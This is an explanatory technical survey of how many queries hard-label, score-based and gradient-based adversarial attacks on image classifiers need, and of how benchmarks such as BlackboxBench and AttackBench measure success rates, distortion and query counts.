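# How many queries hard-label adversarial attacks need, compared with score-based and gradient-based attacks on image classifiers

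## The three kinds of access and what counts as a query

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though a person would still recognise what it shows. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration. Most attacks repeatedly submit an altered image to the classifier and use the output to choose a better alteration. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the classifier returns.

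Researchers distinguish three kinds of access. An attacker with gradient access (the white-box setting) has the model itself and can calculate how a small change in any input value would change the model's error. An attacker with score access can only submit images and see the classifier's confidence in each class. An attacker with hard-label access can also submit images, but sees only the name of the top class. Many papers call this setting "decision-based".

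### Images, distances and success

A colour image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A classifier f maps each image in [0,1]^d to one of K classes. Internally, it computes K scores, $F_1(x), \dots, F_K(x)$, which may be probabilities or logits (the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities). The predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score.

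Most measurements in this field use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most networks use its images at 224 by 224 pixels, where d = 150,528. Inception-v3, common in older papers, uses 299 by 299 pixels, where d = 268,203. An attack that probed input values one at a time would need 49 times as many queries on a 224-pixel ImageNet classifier as on a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a query count is hard to interpret without the dataset and resolution.

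The perturbation size, or distortion, is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. It is usually measured with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distortion that still counts as success. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, lets each value change by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Budgets do not carry over from one norm or dataset to another. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 on any dataset, but an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 19.4 on ImageNet at 224 pixels, because the ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the number of values.

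Success also depends on the goal. An untargeted attack on an image with true label y succeeds with any other label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label t, which the attacker (or the experimenter) fixes in advance. An indicator function records both cases, in the form that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use:

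$$\Phi(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') \neq y \text{ (untargeted), or } f(x') = t \text{ (targeted)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An adversarial example within the budget satisfies both Φ(x′) = 1 and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Evaluations usually attack only images that the model already classifies correctly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) found this convention implicit across the 164 black-box attacks it surveyed. Including misclassified images would lower the average query count, because they need no attack and would add counts near zero.

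### What one query returns

| Access | What one query returns | On ImageNet at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the loss for every input value, and all scores | 150,528 derivatives, 1,000 scores |
| Score | Confidence in every class | 1,000 scores |
| Top-k | The k highest classes with their scores | For example, 5 labels and 5 scores |
| Hard-label | The top class | 1 label |

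To obtain a gradient, the attacker runs the image through the network (a forward pass) and then propagates the error back to the input (a backward pass). Papers count this differently. If a query is one submitted image and whatever is returned for it, a gradient step is one query. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, counts each forward and backward pass separately, so the same step is two queries. It does this because the number of steps can be misleading. Some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step, while others run restarts or tune their own settings along the way and use many more.

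DeepFool, a gradient attack that approximates the classifier by a linear one, computes a separate gradient for each rival class. In one test on the network ResNet-50, it needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes per image. That is about 7 queries if only forward passes count and 44 if backward passes count too, so any comparison of a gradient attack with a query-based one has to specify which passes it counts.

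The hard-label case has no such ambiguity, since every query is one forward pass. The model returns one of K class labels, but an untargeted attack only needs to know whether that label differs from y, and a targeted attack only needs to know whether it is the target class t. Each query therefore gives the attack the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Real interfaces often fall between full scores and a bare label. According to its *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page, Google Cloud's image-recognition service returns a label's score as a number between 0 and 1. For safe-search categories, such as adult or violent content, it returns only one of five likelihood levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to keep results stable across model upgrades. An attacker who sees only these levels learns nothing from a small change to the image unless the underlying score moves into another level.

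Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured what such restrictions cost. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. With all the scores, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images at a median of 11,550 queries. With the top class and its score alone, it succeeded on 93.6% at a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, the figures were 90% and 2.7 million. Losing most of the scores multiplied the cost by about four, and losing the last one multiplied it by more than fifty again. The final factor says a good deal about the method, though. Without scores, the attack rebuilt a substitute by adding random noise to the image many times over and checking how often the target class still came out on top, which is an expensive way to use labels. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the label-only attack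 on 100 images, against 1,000 for the other two. (Their "label-only" setting covers ranked lists of labels without scores as well; the experiment used the top label.)

Top-k access is probably the most common arrangement in commercial services, but researchers have studied it the least. Suya and colleagues found one earlier attack designed for it and built a stronger one by adapting the Square Attack, a leading score-based method. In a targeted test with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top class's score visible, their attack clearly beat the earlier top-k attack but did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack that uses no scores. An attacker who has a score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so extra information cannot increase the number of queries the best possible attack needs. Existing attacks may fail to use that information because nobody has worked out how, so published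 query counts for any setting depend partly on which attacks have been developed so far.

### Two different optimisation problems

Hard-label attacks get less information from each query than score-based attacks, and they usually solve a different problem too. A score-based attack usually starts from the original image and looks for a misclassified one within a fixed perturbation limit, whereas a hard-label attack usually starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it closer to the original.

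A score-based attack starts at the clean image, or close to it, and stays within distance ε of it throughout. It tries to lower the margin, which is the gap between the score of the true class and the score of the strongest rival:

$$\min_{x' :\, \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} M(x'), \qquad M(x') = F_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x').$$

Once the margin drops below zero, the label has flipped and the attack stops. For a targeted attack the margin becomes $\max_{c \neq t} F_c(x') - F_t(x')$. Some papers reverse the sign and maximise. In the standard procedure, as *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) summarises it, the attacker proposes a new image inside the ε-ball, queries it, keeps it if the margin went down, and repeats until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

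With labels alone that loop has nothing to work on. Close to a correctly classified image, nearly every small change returns the same label, and the attacker cannot tell a useful change from a useless one. So a hard-label attack typically starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however badly distorted it is, and shrinks the distortion while keeping the wrong label:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x') = 1.$$

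The code for *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, starts score-based attacks outside the adversarial region (the set of images where Φ = 1) and hard-label attacks inside it.

An untargeted attack can easily find a starting point, because any wrong label will do. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) drew images of random noise until the classifier mislabelled one. A targeted attack needs a starting point that the classifier assigns to the target class t, so the attacker usually supplies a real picture of that class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a picture helps. From each of 5,000 images, they moved outward along a fixed direction, raising or lowering every input value by the same amount, and checked 200 distances for the target class. On ImageNet, directions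 derived from a picture of an unrelated class reached the target 0.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for directions derived from a picture of the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the figures were 21.5% and 38.7%. Random search for a starting point is therefore very unlikely to succeed on ImageNet, and even a picture of the target class does not guarantee one for an attack that, like theirs, keeps only the sign of each change.

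The two formulations also fail differently. When a score-based attack runs out of queries, the classifier usually still labels its image correctly. When a hard-label attack runs out, its image is misclassified but too distorted, and the attack might have succeeded under a larger ε. This is one reason papers on the two settings tend to report different metrics. Gradient attacks use both formulations. Cinà and colleagues separate those that do the most damage within a fixed distortion budget from those that look for the smallest distortion that works.

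Access and formulation do not always match. The top-k attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses scores, yet it starts from an image of the target class, because otherwise that class would not appear among the top k and there would be no score to follow. The distinction between score and hard-label access still matters in practice. The defence that Fu and colleagues propose distorts the reported gap between the top two scores but leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it can disrupt an attack that follows that gap but has no effect on a hard-label attack.

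### Who has which access

Gradient access is mainly available to developers who test their own models and to anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Few outside attackers of a commercial service have it. It is still worth studying, mainly because a test with full knowledge of the model shows how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

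An attacker has score access whenever an interface displays confidences. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more often successful, which makes them a serious risk for classifiers that have to return scores. Access to the full set of scores is rarer than the research literature suggests, because a service with thousands of labels has no reason to return them all. Suya and colleagues point to exceptions, such as services with few classes and models that run on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, which hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries.

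Hard-label access fits a face-recognition check that returns only "match" or "no match", or a photo application that tags pictures without confidence scores. Papers on hard-label attacks often present it as the norm for commercial services. Xu and colleagues write that cloud vision interfaces often reveal only the final decision, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses an online interface that returns the top label as its example. However, a large cloud vision service from Google does return scores, according to its documentation. Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on two models from the company Clarifai without using the confidences that its interface supplied. The hard-label setting is a sound lower limit on what an attacker can see, but anyone assessing a particular product should first read its interface documentation.

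Queries take time and cost money, whatever the interface returns. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) noted that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, and that a provider may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, their label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 for a single image.

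### From the Boundary Attack to 2026

Attacks with gradient access came first. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, trace the development from the Fast Gradient Sign Method of 2014, which uses one forward and one backward pass, to attacks that need only queries. ZOO, an early score-based attack that estimates the gradient from scores, appeared in 2017. That December, Brendel and colleagues named decision-based attacks as a separate category and introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves along the edge of the adversarial region towards the original image. On ResNet-50 it found distortions nearly as small as DeepFool's, but it took 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool took 44 forward and backward passes in total.

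Much of the later work has tried to reduce that number. HopSkipJump, from April 2019, used the labels to estimate a direction of improvement, whereas the Boundary Attack discarded the information from its failed steps. OPT and Sign-OPT treat the problem as a search for the best direction in which to move away from the original image. RayS dropped gradient estimates in 2020, and SurFree did the same later that year. Since then, some attacks have added a surrogate model that the attacker owns, and Xu and colleagues have used momentum methods from numerical optimisation. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues evaluated targeted attacks at budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries.

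Mahmood and Rathbun say SurFree finds adversarial examples in 500 queries or fewer, and NIST says recent techniques typically need under 1,000. Only part of the more than thousandfold drop from 1.2 million is a real improvement, because the newer attacks stop much earlier. The 1.2 million figure counts queries until the Boundary Attack had converged on the smallest distortion it could find, and Brendel and colleagues noted that it needed far fewer to reach a distortion people would not notice. NIST also gives its figure without a perturbation size.

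## Choosing the quantity to measure

A hard-label attack can usually move its image a little closer to the original by using more queries, so the number of queries it needs depends on the distance it has to reach. An experimenter can fix that distance and count queries, or fix the number of queries and measure the distance. Papers on score-based attacks mostly count queries, while papers on hard-label attacks mostly measure distance, so their results are hard to compare.

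### Fixed ε or fixed query budget

With ε fixed, an experiment yields an attack success rate (ASR), an average query number (AQN) and a median query number (MQN). The ASR is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within ε before the query budget runs out. The AQN and MQN are usually computed over successful attacks only, as Zheng and colleagues define them for BlackboxBench. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports the same three quantities.

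An evaluation can fix the query budget and measure the distance between the original and adversarial images. Xu and colleagues attack 1,000 images and report the mean ℓ2 distortion after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 queries, continuing to 20,000 for targeted attacks. Plotting these means against the number of queries gives a distortion-query curve, which typically falls steeply and then flattens.

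Each way of reporting results suits one kind of attack. A score-based attack stays within a distance ε of the original image, so its results vary in whether it succeeds and how many queries it needs. A hard-label attack starts from a misclassified image, so only its distance from the original changes. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats score-based attacks as having three measurements (success, distance and queries), but the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump as effectively having only distance and queries, because their success rate stays near 100% throughout.

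A perturbation budget can still be used to evaluate hard-label attacks, although Zheng and colleagues argue that it no longer applies and, for one analysis, plot the mean squared error (MSE) of the altered image against queries instead. Xu and colleagues calculate a success rate by applying a threshold to a hard-label attack's distances afterwards, and BlackboxBench's own leaderboard lists an attack success rate (ASR) for every hard-label attack.

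Researchers who compare black-box numerical optimisers face the same choice, since these optimisers also learn about a problem one evaluation at a time. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, argue for fixing the target and counting the evaluations needed to reach it, because only a count has a general quantitative meaning. This applies to attacks too. Halving the number of queries means the same thing on any classifier, while halving the distortion may be a large gain on one model and a trivial one on another. However, some runs never reach the target, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle them.

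### The surface that contains both

Let $D_i(q)$ be the smallest distortion among the adversarial examples that an attack has found for image i in its first q queries, and let it be infinite until the attack has found one. For N images, define

$$S(\varepsilon, q) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : D_i(q) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

One quantity to measure is the attack success rate (ASR) at perturbation budget ε and query budget q. Raising q at a fixed ε gives the curve of success against queries, and raising ε at a fixed q gives the curve of success against distortion. Dong, Fu and colleagues use both curves as their main evidence in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*.

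The usual summary numbers all come from this surface. The median number of queries is the q at which the fixed-ε curve crosses one half, and the median distortion is the ε at which the fixed-q curve does. The means are areas above the curves:

$$\text{mean distortion at } q = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - S(\varepsilon, q)\bigr)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad \text{mean queries at } \varepsilon = \sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} \bigl(1 - S(\varepsilon, q)\bigr).$$

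The sum counts every failed attack as having used the full query budget Q.

One run of a hard-label attack gives results for every distortion limit at each query count, provided the experimenter logs the smallest distortion found so far after every query. A score-based attack takes the distortion limit ε as an input, so one run gives results for only that limit. Dong and colleagues find the smallest distortion at which such an attack succeeds by repeating it in a binary search over ε. They count an attack that minimises distortion as a failure if its final distortion is above ε.

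Two attacks can rank differently at different points on the surface. Wu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the momentum variant of the Basic Iterative Method has a higher success rate than the basic version at small ℓ2 distances, but the basic version overtakes it as success rates approach 100%. Rankings of hard-label attacks can also change. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted results on Inception-v4, GeoDA, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat, reaches a mean distortion of 20.1 after 2,000 queries, against 48.2 for Sign-OPT. At 8,000 queries they are nearly level (11.0 and 11.1), and at 10,000 Sign-OPT has the lower distortion, 8.8 against 9.7.

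Wu and colleagues found that most attack papers compare methods at only one or a few points, and that papers with curves don't summarise them with a number. They instead divide a range of distances into equal parts, run each attack with many parameter settings, keep the best result in each part, fit a curve and compare the areas underneath. Comparing areas is better than comparing single points, but the area depends on the range the experimenter picks. Keeping the best of many settings also assumes that the attacker can tune in advance on a copy of the system, and it favours attacks with more parameters to tune. When two curves cross, reporting where they cross is more useful than comparing their areas.

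### Averages that leave out the failures

An average query number (AQN) computed only over successful attacks is misleading without the attack success rate (ASR). For example, one of the BlackboxBench leaderboard's hard-label tables for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 gives the Boundary Attack an AQN of 2,103 and HopSkipJump an AQN of 2,692. The Boundary Attack appears to need 22% fewer queries, but its ASR is 0.05, compared with 0.90 for HopSkipJump.

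The table appears to cover ℓ2 attacks, because it includes the Boundary Attack and Triangle Attack but not RayS, which works only in the ℓ∞ norm. Every count is below 10,000, the limit that Zheng and colleagues set for untargeted attacks. The average must also exclude failures, because if the 95% of attacks that failed had each counted as 10,000 queries, it would be at least 9,500.

Let p be the attack success rate (ASR), A the average number of queries (AQN) over successful attacks, and Q the query budget. Counting each failure as Q queries gives an average of pA + (1 − p)Q. For the Boundary Attack that is 0.05 × 2,103 + 0.95 × 10,000, or about 9,605. For HopSkipJump it is 0.90 × 2,692 + 0.10 × 10,000, or about 3,423. This reverses the ranking by A, with the Boundary Attack averaging almost three times as many queries as HopSkipJump.

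| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, ℓ2, at most 10,000 queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 5% | 90% |
| AQN, successes only | 2,103 | 2,692 |
| MQN, successes only | 1,566 | 1,557 |
| Average, failures charged 10,000 | about 9,605 | about 3,423 |
| All queries divided by successes | about 192,000 | about 3,800 |

Counting a failed run as 10,000 queries favours the attack that fails more often. *COCO* (2016), which describes the optimiser-testing platform, points out that an unsuccessful run has no defined runtime, only a lower bound equal to the evaluations it used. An attack that failed after 10,000 queries might have needed 10,001 or ten million, so 9,605 is a lower bound.

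The last row of the table uses a different measure, the average runtime, which comes from optimiser testing. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) defines it as all evaluations, including those of failed runs, divided by the number of successes. In the notation above it is A + Q(1 − p)/p. For an attacker who has many images and can use any that work, it is the average number of queries needed to get one adversarial example. However, it is very sensitive to small changes in ASR when the ASR is low. The leaderboard rounds to two decimals, so the Boundary Attack's ASR of 0.05 could be anywhere between 0.045 and 0.055, which puts its average runtime between about 174,000 and 214,000 queries.

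Zheng and colleagues use a simpler correction, AQN divided by ASR, to compare how hard different networks are to attack. This ratio equals A + A(1 − p)/p, which is the average runtime if each failure counts as A queries, the average for a success, instead of the full budget Q. The correction raises the query count when attacks fail, as it should, but it still heavily undercounts the queries used in failures whenever A is far below Q.

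The problem is worst with defended models, because a defence that stops most attacks leaves only the easy images in the average. On the BlackboxBench leaderboard, in what appears to be the untargeted ℓ2 setting, the score-based attack ZO-signSGD has an ASR of 99.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 17.2% on an adversarially trained network. Its AQN is nevertheless lower on the adversarially trained network, at 400 compared with 596. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 643 for the ordinary network and 8,349 for the adversarially trained one.

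Papers still differ in how they treat failed attacks. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that adds small occluding marks to an image, counts each failed attack as using the full query limit in its main tables and reports success-only statistics in a supplement. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack*, from the same year, averages only over successful attacks, so the two papers' query counts are not directly comparable.

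### Choosing ε

Moving the perturbation budget can turn a strong attack into a weak one with no change to the attack. A common ℓ2 threshold, which Xu and colleagues use, is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.001 \cdot d}.$$

The rule ε = √(0.001d) allows the same typical change per input value at any resolution. An ℓ2 distance of ε spread evenly over the d input values changes each by ε/√d = √0.001 ≈ 0.0316, or about 8/255. The rule is equivalent to requiring an MSE of at most 0.001, since the MSE is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by d. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which varies the input size, reports distortion as MSE.

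BlackboxBench instead sets ε = 3 for ℓ2 attacks, whatever the dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 pixels | ImageNet, 299 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values d | 3,072 | 150,528 | 268,203 |
| √(0.001·d) | 1.75 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Typical change per value at ε = 3 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 | 1.5/255 |

An ℓ2 threshold of 3 is 1.7 times looser than the √(0.001·d) rule on CIFAR-10 and about four times stricter on ImageNet at 224 pixels, where the rule gives 12.3. An attack that brings a 224-pixel image to an ℓ2 distortion of 10 therefore succeeds under the rule, but under the threshold of 3 it would keep making queries until it reached 3 or exhausted its query budget.

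Distortions near 10 are common at the query budgets that papers report. On Inception-v4, which takes 299-pixel images, Xu and colleagues list 21 attack variants with untargeted results. After 10,000 queries, all 21 have a mean distortion below √(0.001·d), which is about 16.4 for these images, but the lowest mean is 3.05. Comparing ImageNet success rates at ε = 3 for one group of attacks with rates at ε = √(0.001·d) for another would therefore show a large gap, even though the two groups might perform identically.

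BlackboxBench's ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on ImageNet at 224 pixels. The benchmark's ℓ2 budget is larger than that distance on CIFAR-10 and much smaller on ImageNet, so a gap between its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ success rates partly reflects the difference in budgets.

### Means and medians

A few difficult images can pull the mean distortion well above the median. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and reported both the mean distortion and the share of images with distortion below √(0.001·d), where d is the input dimension. After 2,000 queries, their baseline Prior-OPT, guided by two surrogate models, had a mean distortion of 18.1, but 50.1% of images were below the threshold, so the median was too. If the model takes its usual 224-pixel input, the threshold is 12.3, and the mean was at least 47% higher than the median.

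The two summaries can rank attacks differently. After 4,000 queries on the same model, Xu and colleagues' PARS-OPT had a lower mean than Prior-OPT (12.25 against 12.66), but Prior-OPT had a higher ASR (65.6% against 65.1%). The ASR gap is five images in a thousand, too few to support a ranking.

The median query count has another advantage if the experimenter takes it over all attacked images, not only the successes. As long as more than half the attacks succeed, the median doesn't depend on the query count assigned to failures, provided that count is above the median. HopSkipJump's median in the table above would rise only slightly, from 1,557 to roughly the 56th percentile of its successes. The Boundary Attack's would be "more than 10,000". The mean is still the figure to use for calculating the total number of queries.

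### Which images and which queries count

Papers use different denominators for the ASR. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified images for untargeted attacks but by the number of all images for targeted ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* counts only correctly classified images. The difference can be large on ImageNet. BlackboxBench's ResNet-50 classifies 76% of the validation images correctly, so including the other 24% at zero queries would cut an AQN by about a quarter.

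Targeted results also depend on how the target class is chosen. Dong and colleagues choose it at random, Xu and colleagues take the next class in numerical order, and Zheng and colleagues use the class that the model ranks in the middle for that image. A class the model already ranks second would usually be far easier to reach.

Hard-label attacks must first find a misclassified image, and they often then search for the decision boundary on the line between that image and the original. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length takes about ten queries, which is negligible in a budget of 100,000. But initialisation can use much of a small budget. A sweep of 200 distances along one line, like the one in Yuan and colleagues' test of starting pictures, would use 40% of a 500-query budget. Some runs never find a starting point, so their distortion is infinite. A mean distortion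 has to leave these runs out or assign them a value, which brings back the problem of hidden failures. Zheng and colleagues' plot of queries per image includes hard-label attacks only on images where initialisation succeeded.

Batching also makes the count ambiguous. Many attacks submit a group of candidates at once to make full use of the hardware. If the third image in a batch of 100 succeeds, the classifier has still processed 100, and a paid service would charge for all of them. A count of 3 would be correct only for an attack that submits images one at a time and stops at the first success. *STROKE* counts "candidate-evaluation rounds", which equal queries only if each round submits one image. Step-wise counting may also explain why SignFlip has a median of exactly 120 queries on four different CIFAR-10 networks in the BlackboxBench leaderboard.

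### What a report should state

A reader needs at least the following to compare one query count with another:

- The dataset, the input resolution and the pixel scale. Wu and colleagues scale CIFAR-10 values from 0 to 1 but ImageNet values from 0 to 255, which multiplies every ImageNet distance by 255.
- The access each attack had, including any surrogate model and the starting image. Suya and colleagues found papers that tested baselines under tighter restrictions than the new attack, which makes the baselines look weaker than they are.
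- The norm, ε, the goal and, for targeted attacks, the rule for choosing the target class.
- The number of images, and whether the classifier labelled them all correctly beforehand.
- The query budget, the ASR and the AQN, with a statement of whether the average includes failures. From these a reader can redo the correction above. If any one is missing, that becomes impossible.
- The median over all images, and for hard-label attacks the distortion at several query budgets, including small ones.
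- Whether the count includes initialisation, boundary searches and every image in a batch.
- The attack's parameter settings, and whether the experimenter tuned them separately for each ε.

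## Setting the reference with gradient-based attacks

Suppose a hard-label attack reaches an ℓ2 distortion of 2.0 on some image after 5,000 queries. That is close to the minimum if the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on that image has size 1.9, but far above it if the smallest has size 0.3. Judging the attack therefore requires an estimate of the minimum for each image. Computing it exactly is usually impractical for networks the size of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, so experimenters use the smallest distortion that any attack has found. This normally comes from a gradient-based attack, because the gradient at each step gives a direction in which to change every input value.

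Let $d^*_i$ be the smallest known distortion on image i. The ratio $D_i(q)/d^*_i$ measures how far a query-limited attack is from this best known result after q queries. A stronger attack might lower $d^*_i$, so the ratio can understate the real gap but never overstate it. When an experiment fixes ε, the reference is the success rate of a strong gradient attack at the same ε.

### Projected gradient descent

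Most gradient attacks with a fixed perturbation budget are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). It raises the classifier's error on the true label while keeping the image inside the allowed set S, which contains every valid image within distance ε of the original x. The usual error measure is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Each iteration has three steps:

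1. Run the current image $x^{(k)}$ forward through the network, compute L, and propagate it back to get the gradient $\nabla L$ for every input value.
2. Move a distance η in the direction that raises L fastest. Under an ℓ∞ budget this means adding η or −η to each value according to the sign of its derivative. Under an ℓ2 budget it means adding $\eta\,\nabla L / \|\nabla L\|_2$.
3. Project the result back onto S, which gives $x^{(k+1)}$.

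The sign appears in the ℓ∞ version because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. Once one value has moved by η, moving all the others by η doesn't increase the norm. For ℓ∞, projection keeps each value within ε of its starting point. With ε = 8 and η = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and a fifth step in the same direction leaves it at 108. For ℓ2, projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

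One iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, so 100 iterations cost 200 passes.

The step size η matters a lot. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticised standard PGD for keeping η fixed regardless of how many iterations remain or whether progress has stalled. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with η = 2ε and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. It checks its progress at preset iterations (22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-iteration run). If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, APGD halves η and resumes from the best image so far. On 43 defended models, APGD beat the best of six PGD configurations on 32 to 37 of them, depending on the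 loss.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD and APGD take ε as an input, so Cinà and colleagues search over ε to find a minimum distance, as Dong and colleagues do. For ℓ∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, it bisects the interval between them. If the smallest budget at which the attack works is 5/255, the runs at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 fail and the run at 8/255 succeeds. Six more runs reduce the interval's width from 4/255 to one sixteenth of 1/255. These ten runs share 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 gradient steps.

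DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") avoids the outer loop. After each normalised gradient step, it rescales the perturbation to a chosen ℓ2 length. If the current image is misclassified, DDN makes that length slightly smaller for the next step, and otherwise slightly larger. The image ends up crossing back and forth over the decision boundary while its distance from the original settles near a minimum. Each step again takes one forward and one backward pass, and a single run uses all 2,000 passes.

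### What AttackBench measured

AttackBench (AAAI 2025) compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images, against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Two of the nine models have no defence. The paper reports 815 experiments, although its own breakdown adds up to 650.

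Every attack used its default settings and was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around each model counted the passes. After the limit, the wrapper returned a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack could keep running without making progress. The wrapper also stored the best adversarial example found, since many implementations return only the last one.

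The ranking uses a measure called optimality. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the robust accuracy under attack a, meaning the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when the attack may use distortion up to ε. The reference attack a* takes, for each image, the smallest distortion that any of the tested attacks found. Let ρ be the accuracy without any attack and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which a* fools the model on every image. The score of attack a on one model is

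$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_{a^*}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon_0 - m_a}{\varepsilon_0 - m_{a^*}}.$$

Here $m_a$ is the mean distortion over correctly classified images, with each distortion capped at $\varepsilon_0$. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known distortion on every image. Global optimality is the average score over all models for a dataset.

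The score depends on $\varepsilon_0$ as well as on the distortions, as the second form of the equation shows, so a score of 95% does not mean the perturbations are 5% larger than necessary. Suppose the best mean distortion is 0.10 and an attack averages 0.15, which is 50% worse. The attack scores 87.5% with $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.5 and 94.4% with $\varepsilon_0$ = 1. The most resistant image sets $\varepsilon_0$, so one outlier can make all the attacks look close to optimal. The ranking is still useful, but anyone who needs a reference distance should use the distortions themselves.

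The table gives global optimality for the leading ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. APGDt runs APGD targeting several specific wrong classes and keeps the best result. BIM is an older form of PGD, while FMN and PDPGD are more recent attacks that minimise the perturbation. A dash means the attack was outside the top five or does not support the norm.

| Attack | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ImageNet | ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ImageNet |
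|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGDt | 92.2% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| APGD | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| DDN | 92.9% | 98.6% | – | – |
| FMN | 90.8% | 97.1% | – | 98.2% |
| BIM | – | 97.3% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| PDPGD | – | – | 90.8% | 98.2% |

In the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change, σ-zero led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. In the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2% and APGD led on ImageNet with 98%.

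Some of the top attacks used much less than the full budget. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, APGDt averaged 522 forward and 482 backward passes, about half as many as DDN used for nearly the same score. Nearly all of the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its raw size does not determine how far the image moves. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

DeepFool did much worse, which affects older comparisons. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack came close to DeepFool's distortions on ResNet-50. But on AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Foolbox version of DeepFool scored 67.2% for ℓ2, compared with 98.9% for APGDt. Matching DeepFool is therefore weak evidence that an attack is near the minimum distortion. Because the models differ, these scores don't show how far the Boundary Attack was from the minimum on ResNet-50.

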